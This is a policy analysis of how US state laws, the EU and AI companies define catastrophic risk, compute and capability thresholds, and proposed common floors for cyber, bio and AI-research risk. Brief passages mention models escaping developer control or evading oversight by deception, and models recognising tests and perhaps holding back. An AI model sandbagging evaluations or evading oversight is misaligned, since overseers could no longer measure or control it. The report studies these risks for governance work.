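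The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by how the model contributes to it. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
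- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition would cover a model that broke into a power company by itself and caused $1.2 billion in damage. It would not cover a model that helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each, because that larger total would be spread over a thousand incidents. The law sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance qualifies.

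California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It is stricter than Anthropic's proposed scoring system for jailbreaks, which would also discount what weaker public AI models can already do. If ten chatbots gave the same dangerous instructions and no book or website did, each developer in California would still have to treat the instructions as a possible catastrophic risk.

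New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An earlier version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. CSIS attributes that clause to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, and points out that naming one technique would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

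Hochul thought the bill was not specific enough. Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced most of its text with California's. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's almost word for word and take effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law with nearly the same definitions. It takes effect on the same day and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, also requires outside audits. OpenAI has backed the shared wording as the basis for a national standard.

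The figure of 50 people has no scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers lowered it to 50 before the law passed, and New York and Illinois copied the lower figure. Either number would have worked, since the threshold mainly indicates the scale of harm the drafters had in mind, and agreement on one figure matters more than the difference between 50 and 100.

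CSIS attributes the similarity between these laws, and their partial similarity to the EU's, to the same people having worked on them. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped write both California's expert report on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. The same few companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

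### How the states plan to keep their terms current

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes critics' worry that the bill's compute threshold would become obsolete if nobody could update it, covering routine models while missing small ones that better training methods had made dangerous. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the legislature should change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

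The department has to consider that developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, that the test should be simple, and that outsiders should be able to check the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two, but outsiders can only estimate the number of operations unless the developer publishes it.

The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulations, as far as that fits the purpose of SB 53. It currently has little to follow, because the Commerce Department has withdrawn its 10^26 threshold and the federal government's threshold for getting an early look at new models is secret.

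Unlike the European Commission, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must approve before they take effect. Its review also does not have to cover the term "catastrophic risk", so if models began to cause a kind of disaster outside the three listed behaviours, such as the manipulation of millions of voters, no official would have a duty to propose adding it. The EU's code of practice already includes large-scale manipulation.

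New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could use that power to clarify terms without waiting for the legislature. If it does and California's terms stay unclarified, the same words could mean different things in the two states. The three states also face a federal government that wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome.

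California's SB 53 leaves companies part of the work of keeping definitions current. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to review them every year, so the state doesn't have to decide which test results count as dangerous. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, supports starting with disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that two companies can set different thresholds and both comply.

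### One model under each law

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and the United States. A recruitment firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Six months later, the company improves the model with further training, using another 6 × 10^25 operations. Both the EU and the states count the total, now 1.1 × 10^26.

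| | At 5 × 10^25 operations | At 1.1 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU: the model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | The same |
| EU: the ranking tool | High-risk AI system, with duties from December 2027 | The same |
| California: the model | No duties | Frontier model from a large frontier developer |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027: the model | No duties | Frontier model from a large frontier developer |

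The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the states', so a general-purpose model that meets the states' threshold will normally meet the EU's too. A European regulator can therefore usually assume that a model California classes as frontier poses systemic risk, but a Californian regulator cannot assume that a model the EU classes as posing systemic risk is a frontier model. None of the three state laws has a category for the ranking tool.

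Even if the EU and the states adopted the same computing threshold, they would count towards it slightly differently. The AI Act's preamble includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. California's text lists the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but does not mention artificial data. If the shared threshold were 10^26 operations, a company that used 8 × 10^25 for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial data would exceed it by the European method, at 1.1 × 10^26, but could claim to be below it by the Californian one, at 8 × 10^25.

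Some dangerous models would fall outside all of these categories. Suppose a laboratory trains a model only on the genetic sequences of viruses, with 10^24 operations, and it becomes very good at suggesting how to make a virus spread more easily. It is too specialised to be a general-purpose model in the EU or a foundation model in California. It is well below both compute thresholds, and designing viruses is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, but the law he signed a year later has the same gap.

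## Company thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Leading AI companies began setting their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities about two years before California's SB 53 required them to. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised governments that they would set thresholds for risks they considered intolerable.

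Like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, these thresholds describe something and attach a duty to it. When a model gains the described ability, the company adds safeguards. But the same company writes the description, runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the wording when it likes.

### What twelve policies share

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts from the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

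| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Ways of holding the company to account | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting the release of a model | 9 |
| How often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

These counts show that the policies have similar parts, but two companies with capability thresholds may have set them for different abilities or at very different levels. METR noted that each policy was unique. The counts also use the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

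### How three companies word their thresholds

The table paraphrases Anthropic's wording from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Anthropic still listed its July version as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
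| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Helps people with low to medium resources, causing additional expected harm at severe scale | High: gives novices meaningful help |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Stands in for scarce, world-leading experts | None | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without human intervention |
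| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles because of automation | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Delivers a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do. Google DeepMind's are risk thresholds, because they depend on how much harm the model would add. The thresholds for AI research mostly concern how fast AI improves.

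If a company built a model that can break into well-defended networks but let only twenty vetted employees use it, the model would still reach OpenAI's High level because it has that ability. Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that the same model had not crossed its own threshold, since those employees are unlikely to do severe harm with it. The two companies can therefore disagree about a model even if they agree on every test result.

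The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares a novice's chances with those they would have had using the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a team's chances with those it would have using the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. A model that helps only a little more than the chatbots of 2023 could still help much more than the search engines of 2021, so it might count as dangerous by one comparison and not by another.

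The companies' wording is most similar for known weapons, out of the four rows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, believes a common biosafety line is emerging. Anterola and colleagues agree that the three companies describe roughly the same thing, but point out that the companies agree only in their wording.

Companies have often applied safeguards without deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High level for biology, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A company that acts when it cannot rule out an ability will act earlier than one that waits for proof, even if both have published the same threshold. Any common threshold would therefore need a rule on who has the burden of proof.

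### What changed during 2026

Anthropic made the biggest change. Its original policy was to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February rewrite replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the second covers what it thinks the whole industry should do but does not promise to do alone.

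Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The argument has some force, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling models. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both conditions depend on what other companies have built, which Anthropic may not know.

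In the rewrite, Anthropic also removed cyberattacks from the list of thresholds, without settling what the right threshold and safeguards would be. It had said in the previous version that cyberattack capabilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear.

Anthropic no longer says in advance which test results would mean that a model has crossed a threshold. It began moving away from fixed tests in 2024, arguing that they could miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The drawback is that nobody outside the company, such as a rival developer, can check a model against Anthropic's table and be sure of getting the answer Anthropic would give, whereas a chemist can check a molecule against a schedule.

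In May, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams, and in April the company had admitted that, read literally, this included many existing models. A program that summarises scientific papers quickly would significantly help almost any laboratory. The new threshold covers models that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and applies to weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

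Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with a newer model that November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach the High level for cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities.

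Only the Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at that level when it published the framework in 2025. For the High level, it promised tighter security and, if it released the model, safeguards against misuse.

### Expected harm as a product of three numbers

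Anterola and colleagues tried to turn these different wordings into a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could still adopt a stricter one. They argued that without a common minimum, a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds can claim to be as safe as its competitors, which puts pressure on the others to relax theirs.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they started from expected harm:

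expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of online fraud, 10 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $50 million a year. A new AI model then attracts more criminals, who make another 2,000 attempts a year, and 15 per cent of those succeed with the model's help. The model adds 2,000 × 0.15 × $50,000 = $15 million a year in expected harm.

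This calculation follows the researchers' central estimate, in which only the additional attempts benefit from the model. If the existing criminals also used the model and their success rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, that would add $25 million (10,000 × 0.05 × $50,000). The researchers' general formula allows for this.

The next step is to multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and 2 if the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In the fraud example, publishing the weights would raise the added harm from $15 million to $30 million. Safety filters have a multiplier of 0.6 for unskilled attackers, which reduces the original $15 million to $9 million. If only vetted customers have access, the multiplier for the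 same attackers is 0.001, and the harm falls to $15,000.

The multiplier makes it possible to compare OpenAI's kind of threshold with Google DeepMind's. The same ability can be acceptable in one form of release but not in another, and the formula shows how much difference the form of release has to make for this to happen.

### The estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this method to ten kinds of cyberattack, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country's systems. They assumed that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, an estimate from another research group that put the plausible range at $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but most victims never report. Anterola and colleagues then estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add under each form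 of release.

| Release | Multiplier | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multipliers vary with the attacker. Customer checks are likely to stop a petty criminal but keep out far fewer government hackers, who could pose as an ordinary business.

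The researchers compared the results with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To bring Mythos Preview below that threshold, a company would have to keep exposure at about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. It is not known whether any company's vetting achieves that. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often people pass vetting with false identities and how often users get around the safeguards.

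The comparison is loose because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate totals a year of mostly small crimes and the costs of responding to attacks. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the $1 billion only as a rough reference.

The researchers also list other weaknesses. They chose the individual figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, without independent evidence for each one, and the multipliers are their own guesses. The estimate ignores defenders' use of AI, although defence is probably strongest against phishing and other common crimes, which make up 73 per cent of the total. If AI defences cancelled out three-quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the figure for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to about $30.7 billion. That is still far above the reference, so the conclusion about public access holds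 under most changes to the assumptions. The conclusion about vetted customers is less secure. If cybercrime really costs $1 trillion a year, the added harm from vetted access comes to $0.63 billion, and slightly worse vetting would push it over $1 billion.

A more serious problem with using the estimate to set a threshold is that it barely distinguishes between models. It is about $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model of April 2026. For a model that cannot carry out a full attack on a company network, it is still $49.9 billion, because that model would help with phishing. Companies that took the $1 billion line literally would have had to restrict models much weaker than those that worried them in 2026. Those weaker models may well have done that much harm, but companies cannot use the estimate to tell where the new danger begins.

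### The floor the researchers proposed

Perhaps for this reason, Anterola and colleagues based their proposed floor for cyberattacks on a test rather than on the dollar figures. In the test, a model tries to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps. No model had completed all 32 before 2026. The proposal is that a company should add safeguards once a model does so at a rate distinguishable from zero, with higher levels for more advanced abilities, such as breaking into well-defended systems.

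This threshold is much easier to check than "meaningful help" or "severe scale", because other people can run the same test. But models do better when testers let them work for longer, and the researchers found no point at which the improvement stopped, so they fixed the budget at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Without a fixed budget, a company could keep a model below the threshold by ending each attempt early.

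The number of attempts matters just as much. A model with a 5 per cent chance of completing the network on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions by allowing different numbers of attempts, so the researchers want testers to fix the number beforehand.

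They also tried to prevent a single lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, one success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten runs, the interval is about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Requiring the lower end to be above a small positive number, such as 2 per cent, would solve this, although somebody would have to defend that number.

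Nobody could yet enforce a minimum standard shared by all developers. California can penalise a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but not for falling short of a shared standard.

### Two models in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show the difference a written threshold makes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, completed the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, completed it in 2 of 10, according to OpenAI's report on the model.

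OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, which triggered safeguards and a programme that gives vetted users wider access. Mythos Preview did better on the same test, and Anterola and colleagues judged that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Mythos Preview triggered no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had removed the cyber category from its policy six weeks earlier. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to add safeguards.

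The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of a difference in ability than it seems. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded 3 successes in 10, and both models completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. If the two models were equally good, a gap as wide as 2 against 6 would still occur by chance about one time in six. The comparison of the companies' rules still holds because both models succeeded more than once.

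Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work, which is close to the response that the researchers' own estimate implies. Anthropic also says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to comply with SB 53, describes how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence. The statement that the company had no cyber threshold is therefore accurate for its main policy but may not be for everything it had published.

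*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts users' cyber-related requests to Fable 5 into ones it allows, monitors or blocks. But because Anthropic had set no threshold, outsiders could not have predicted these decisions or held the company to them. Anthropic could have decided differently for its next model without breaking its policy.

The gap is odd because Anthropic does consider offensive cyber operations a catastrophic risk. In a legislative proposal that June, Anthropic (2026) listed them among four kinds of risk that the law should require developers to test their models for.

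### Why biology has no number

The researchers applied the same formula to biological weapons but did not produce a figure. For cyberattacks, they could draw on records of break-ins and losses. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people would be hurt. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no data to check their estimates against.

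Tests of AI models don't fill the gap either. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, that people outside the developer have validated, and that the best models have not already mastered. The best models score about 52 per cent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22 per cent for human experts, but an attacker would need more than knowledge.

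The closest thing to a full test is a trial in which people plan a project with or without a model's help. Anthropic ran several and decided beforehand to treat a doubling of scores as a warning sign. People helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model, and people helped by Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The groups were small and the company published no margins of error, so the apparent rise and fall could both be due to chance.

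The chance of success is also limited by the stage a novice is least likely to complete. Suppose a project needs both knowledge and laboratory skill, and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of getting the first right and a 2 per cent chance of getting the second right, for an overall chance of 1 per cent. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise that only to 2 per cent. The researchers would therefore base a threshold on how much a model helps with the practical stages, where novices mostly fail. They also warn that laboratory automation is making those stages easier, so they may not remain a barrier.

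They described what a floor could look like. A panel of experts would estimate the model's effect on each practical stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The model might cross the threshold if the chance of success doubled in the simulation's more pessimistic results. A group of organisations working on the EU's AI rules is already studying how to run such panels.

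Three companies can easily agree on a phrase that none of them has to apply precisely, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the present wording is not enough. In its April report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company said of its lower biological and chemical threshold that it is "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". By then it had been applying the corresponding safeguards for almost a year. The July version of the policy kept this threshold's wording, although Anthropic had already rewritten the threshold for new weapons.

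### Measuring AI research by its speed

The danger from automated AI research is indirect. The worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of more capable ones until safeguards and human understanding can't keep up. Anterola and colleagues thought it impossible to estimate the expected harm because nothing like this has happened before. They used the pace of progress instead because all three companies already refer to it.

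Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress, while OpenAI's sets it at a fivefold increase lasting "several months". Suppose AI normally improves by 12 points a year on some scale. A doubling that lasts a year adds 12 points to the usual progress. A fivefold increase that lasts three months gives 15 points instead of 3, which also adds 12. The two thresholds are therefore equivalent if "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much additional progress.

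The proposed floor is progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. The researchers suggest measuring progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They would fix the normal rate using an early period, because if it kept rising with the latest results, even a very large acceleration might never count as a departure from the trend.

They tested this on Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic had calculated from its own selection of benchmarks. The model scored 161, which was 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, or a rate of about 44 points a year. That was about 2.7 times the rate between two Claude models of 2024 and early 2025, which was about 16 points a year. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

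Anterola and colleagues describe this floor as achievable now, and it is the most complete of their three floors. It is lenient, because they looked for a line that all three companies had in effect already accepted. They recognise that it measures progress made before the new model was available to help with research, so the line would probably be crossed late. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, unless auditors could see the model earlier. A sudden increase in computing power would look the same as automation, but the researchers reply that faster progress deserves more caution whatever causes it.

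Anthropic has found its own version of this threshold hard to define. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its previous AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April, it explained that "double" referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. If more computing power and better methods each normally give a threefold gain in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means two years' worth of gains in one, or about 81-fold. Researchers who worked twice as fast would not necessarily achieve that.

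Under the July version, progress must still be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, but it must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose the best earlier pace was 100 units a year, progress without AI would have slowed to 50, and with AI it is 105. This could have counted as a doubling under the April wording, but it does not under the July wording because 105 is barely above the old record. Anthropic argued that AI is then only making up for a slowdown, so there is little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The change is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and the company made it when its models were getting close.

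Four months later, in a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner, 2026). The report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, said that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company and the other about a single model. The policy allows the threshold to be met either way, because it refers to progress that Anthropic observes or expects. The researchers' floor could not have detected a threshold met through expected progress, since it counts only the scores of finished models.

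Hoffmann and Chamie raised this problem of which unit to classify for statistical classifications. A company can use a threshold for models to identify which model needs safeguards, but a threshold for its rate of progress doesn't single out a model, so the response has to apply to the company's work as a whole. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the rate-of-progress threshold means, among other things, that an outside expert must review the company's risk reports if the public versions leave out important information.

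On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic's policy allows this whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such limits would need a measure of speed that competitors accept, and Anthropic revised its own definition twice in 2026.

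### Models that recognise a test

All the capability thresholds depend on testing, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as companies have noted in recent reports on new models. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in the biology trials. If the model recognised the trial, it may have held back, and its lower score would be a poor measure of its ability.

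In its main policy, Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Other international definitions do not have this difficulty. A nerve agent has the same chemical structure whether or not an inspector is looking, and the number of operations used to train a model does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

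Tests can show that a model has crossed a capability threshold much more convincingly than they can show that it has not. A model cannot fake completing the simulated network, so a success shows that it has the ability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it did not try, or that the testers stopped too early. A harmonised floor would need rules for interpreting failures, such as how much effort testers must make and who decides when the results are unclear.

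## Attempts by governments and companies to agree common AI limits

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and agreed to work on shared thresholds for frontier AI. They planned to identify when its risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) commits them only to "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. The ministers had not yet set any red lines, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* had a headline about countries setting them.

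### What Seoul promised and what followed

The ministers named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks. A system might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not name cyberattacks, although OpenAI's policy of December 2023 already covered them.

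The ministers also listed factors to consider when assessing a model, including its abilities, its safeguards, its likely uses and how many people it reaches. This left open whether they wanted a capability threshold, which uses only the model's abilities, or a risk threshold, which needs all of these factors. China sent officials to the summit but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

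A day earlier, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments, and Tech Monitor noted at the time that nobody had agreed on a common definition. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

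The companies have delivered more than the governments, partly because each company could set its limits without anyone else's agreement. Most of the policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds. The signatories had also promised to stop development if safeguards fell short, but several of the policies give no conditions for halting it. Anthropic has since attached conditions to its commitment to pause.

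The governments produced no thresholds for the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's declaration contained none, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) noted that it was still unclear that August which thresholds would be appropriate.

### What the OECD's experts agreed on

In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, some of them OECD staff, invited 379 specialists to say what a good threshold would look like. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Of these specialists, 166 took part and 116 finished. Those who finished came in fairly equal numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society, but 61 per cent lived in the United States, Britain or France. Another 45 people answered an open consultation on the OECD's website.

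The specialists scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages for ten of them.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Countries should harmonise thresholds internationally | 1.14 |
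| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Training compute should define some thresholds | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents preferred to have a panel of governments, companies, researchers, civil society groups and affected people set the thresholds (1.08). They least liked having each company set its own, as happens under the Seoul commitments.

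The high score for "future-proof" may hide a disagreement, because the word could mean a threshold that stays valid as technology changes or one that is updated often. The researchers meant the second but acknowledged that the word might confuse people. Respondents could have agreed with the statement while thinking of either the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has never needed an update, or WHO's yearly releases.

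The survey also defined "capability threshold" unusually, combining a model's abilities with the safeguards adequate for them. The term more usually concerns ability alone. The survey used "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, a model that can design a dangerous virus has crossed a red line in the survey's sense, even if its developer's filters block every request to do so. It has also crossed a capability threshold in the usual sense, but it may not have crossed one in the survey's sense, because the filters may be adequate. The researchers warned that neither term has a universally accepted definition.

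Respondents disagreed most about compute. Those from companies leaned slightly against using it to decide which models need a closer look (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (0.79). Only 25 people who finished the survey worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the public consultation, 25 people called compute an imperfect stand-in for risk, 26 wanted other thresholds alongside it, and three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves.

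Support for enforcement was also limited. Respondents wanted thresholds that governments could enforce (1.46), but had no collective opinion on a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above a risk threshold. This was mainly because they did not trust current risk estimates. They agreed much more readily that a company should examine such a model further before releasing it (1.49). Companies could accept that rule more easily, but it would still let them release the model after examining it.

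The researchers pointed out that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so the answers may overstate how desirable people thought thresholds were. Some respondents raised that doubt themselves.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

At the Paris summit, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers, researchers and EU officials. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, gives the American aviation regulator's limit as an example. The chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

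An airline with 100 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, flies 400,000 hours a year. At exactly the limit, it would expect one such failure every 2,500 years. No programme of test flights could show that an aircraft is this safe, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems and can land with either. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate the limit allows.

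Participants objected that a similar limit for frontier AI would be hard to set. The systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that it is hard to list what might go wrong. The risk also cannot be calculated from the failure rates of parts, because a model has no separate components with known failure rates. Its copies do not fail independently either, because a jailbreak that works on one will normally work on all of them.

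Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. This is a good reason to start the discussion before the data are complete, but the history of nuclear power also suggests that agreeing on a number can take a long time. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, and the regulator adopted numerical safety goals only in 1986. By then, engineers had learned to estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other equipment. Anterola and colleagues had records of cybercrime losses, but had to leave biological weapons without a figure.

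Participants in Paris also warned that a precise probability can conceal a value judgement. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure reflects both engineering and a decision about how many deaths people will accept in return for cheap flights. Engineers can't make that decision for everybody, and nobody had made it for AI.

### Common terms and joint tests

Governments have made more progress on shared evidence than on shared limits. The Seoul ministers backed an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report is meant to summarize current research for governments, so it does not recommend policies or set thresholds.

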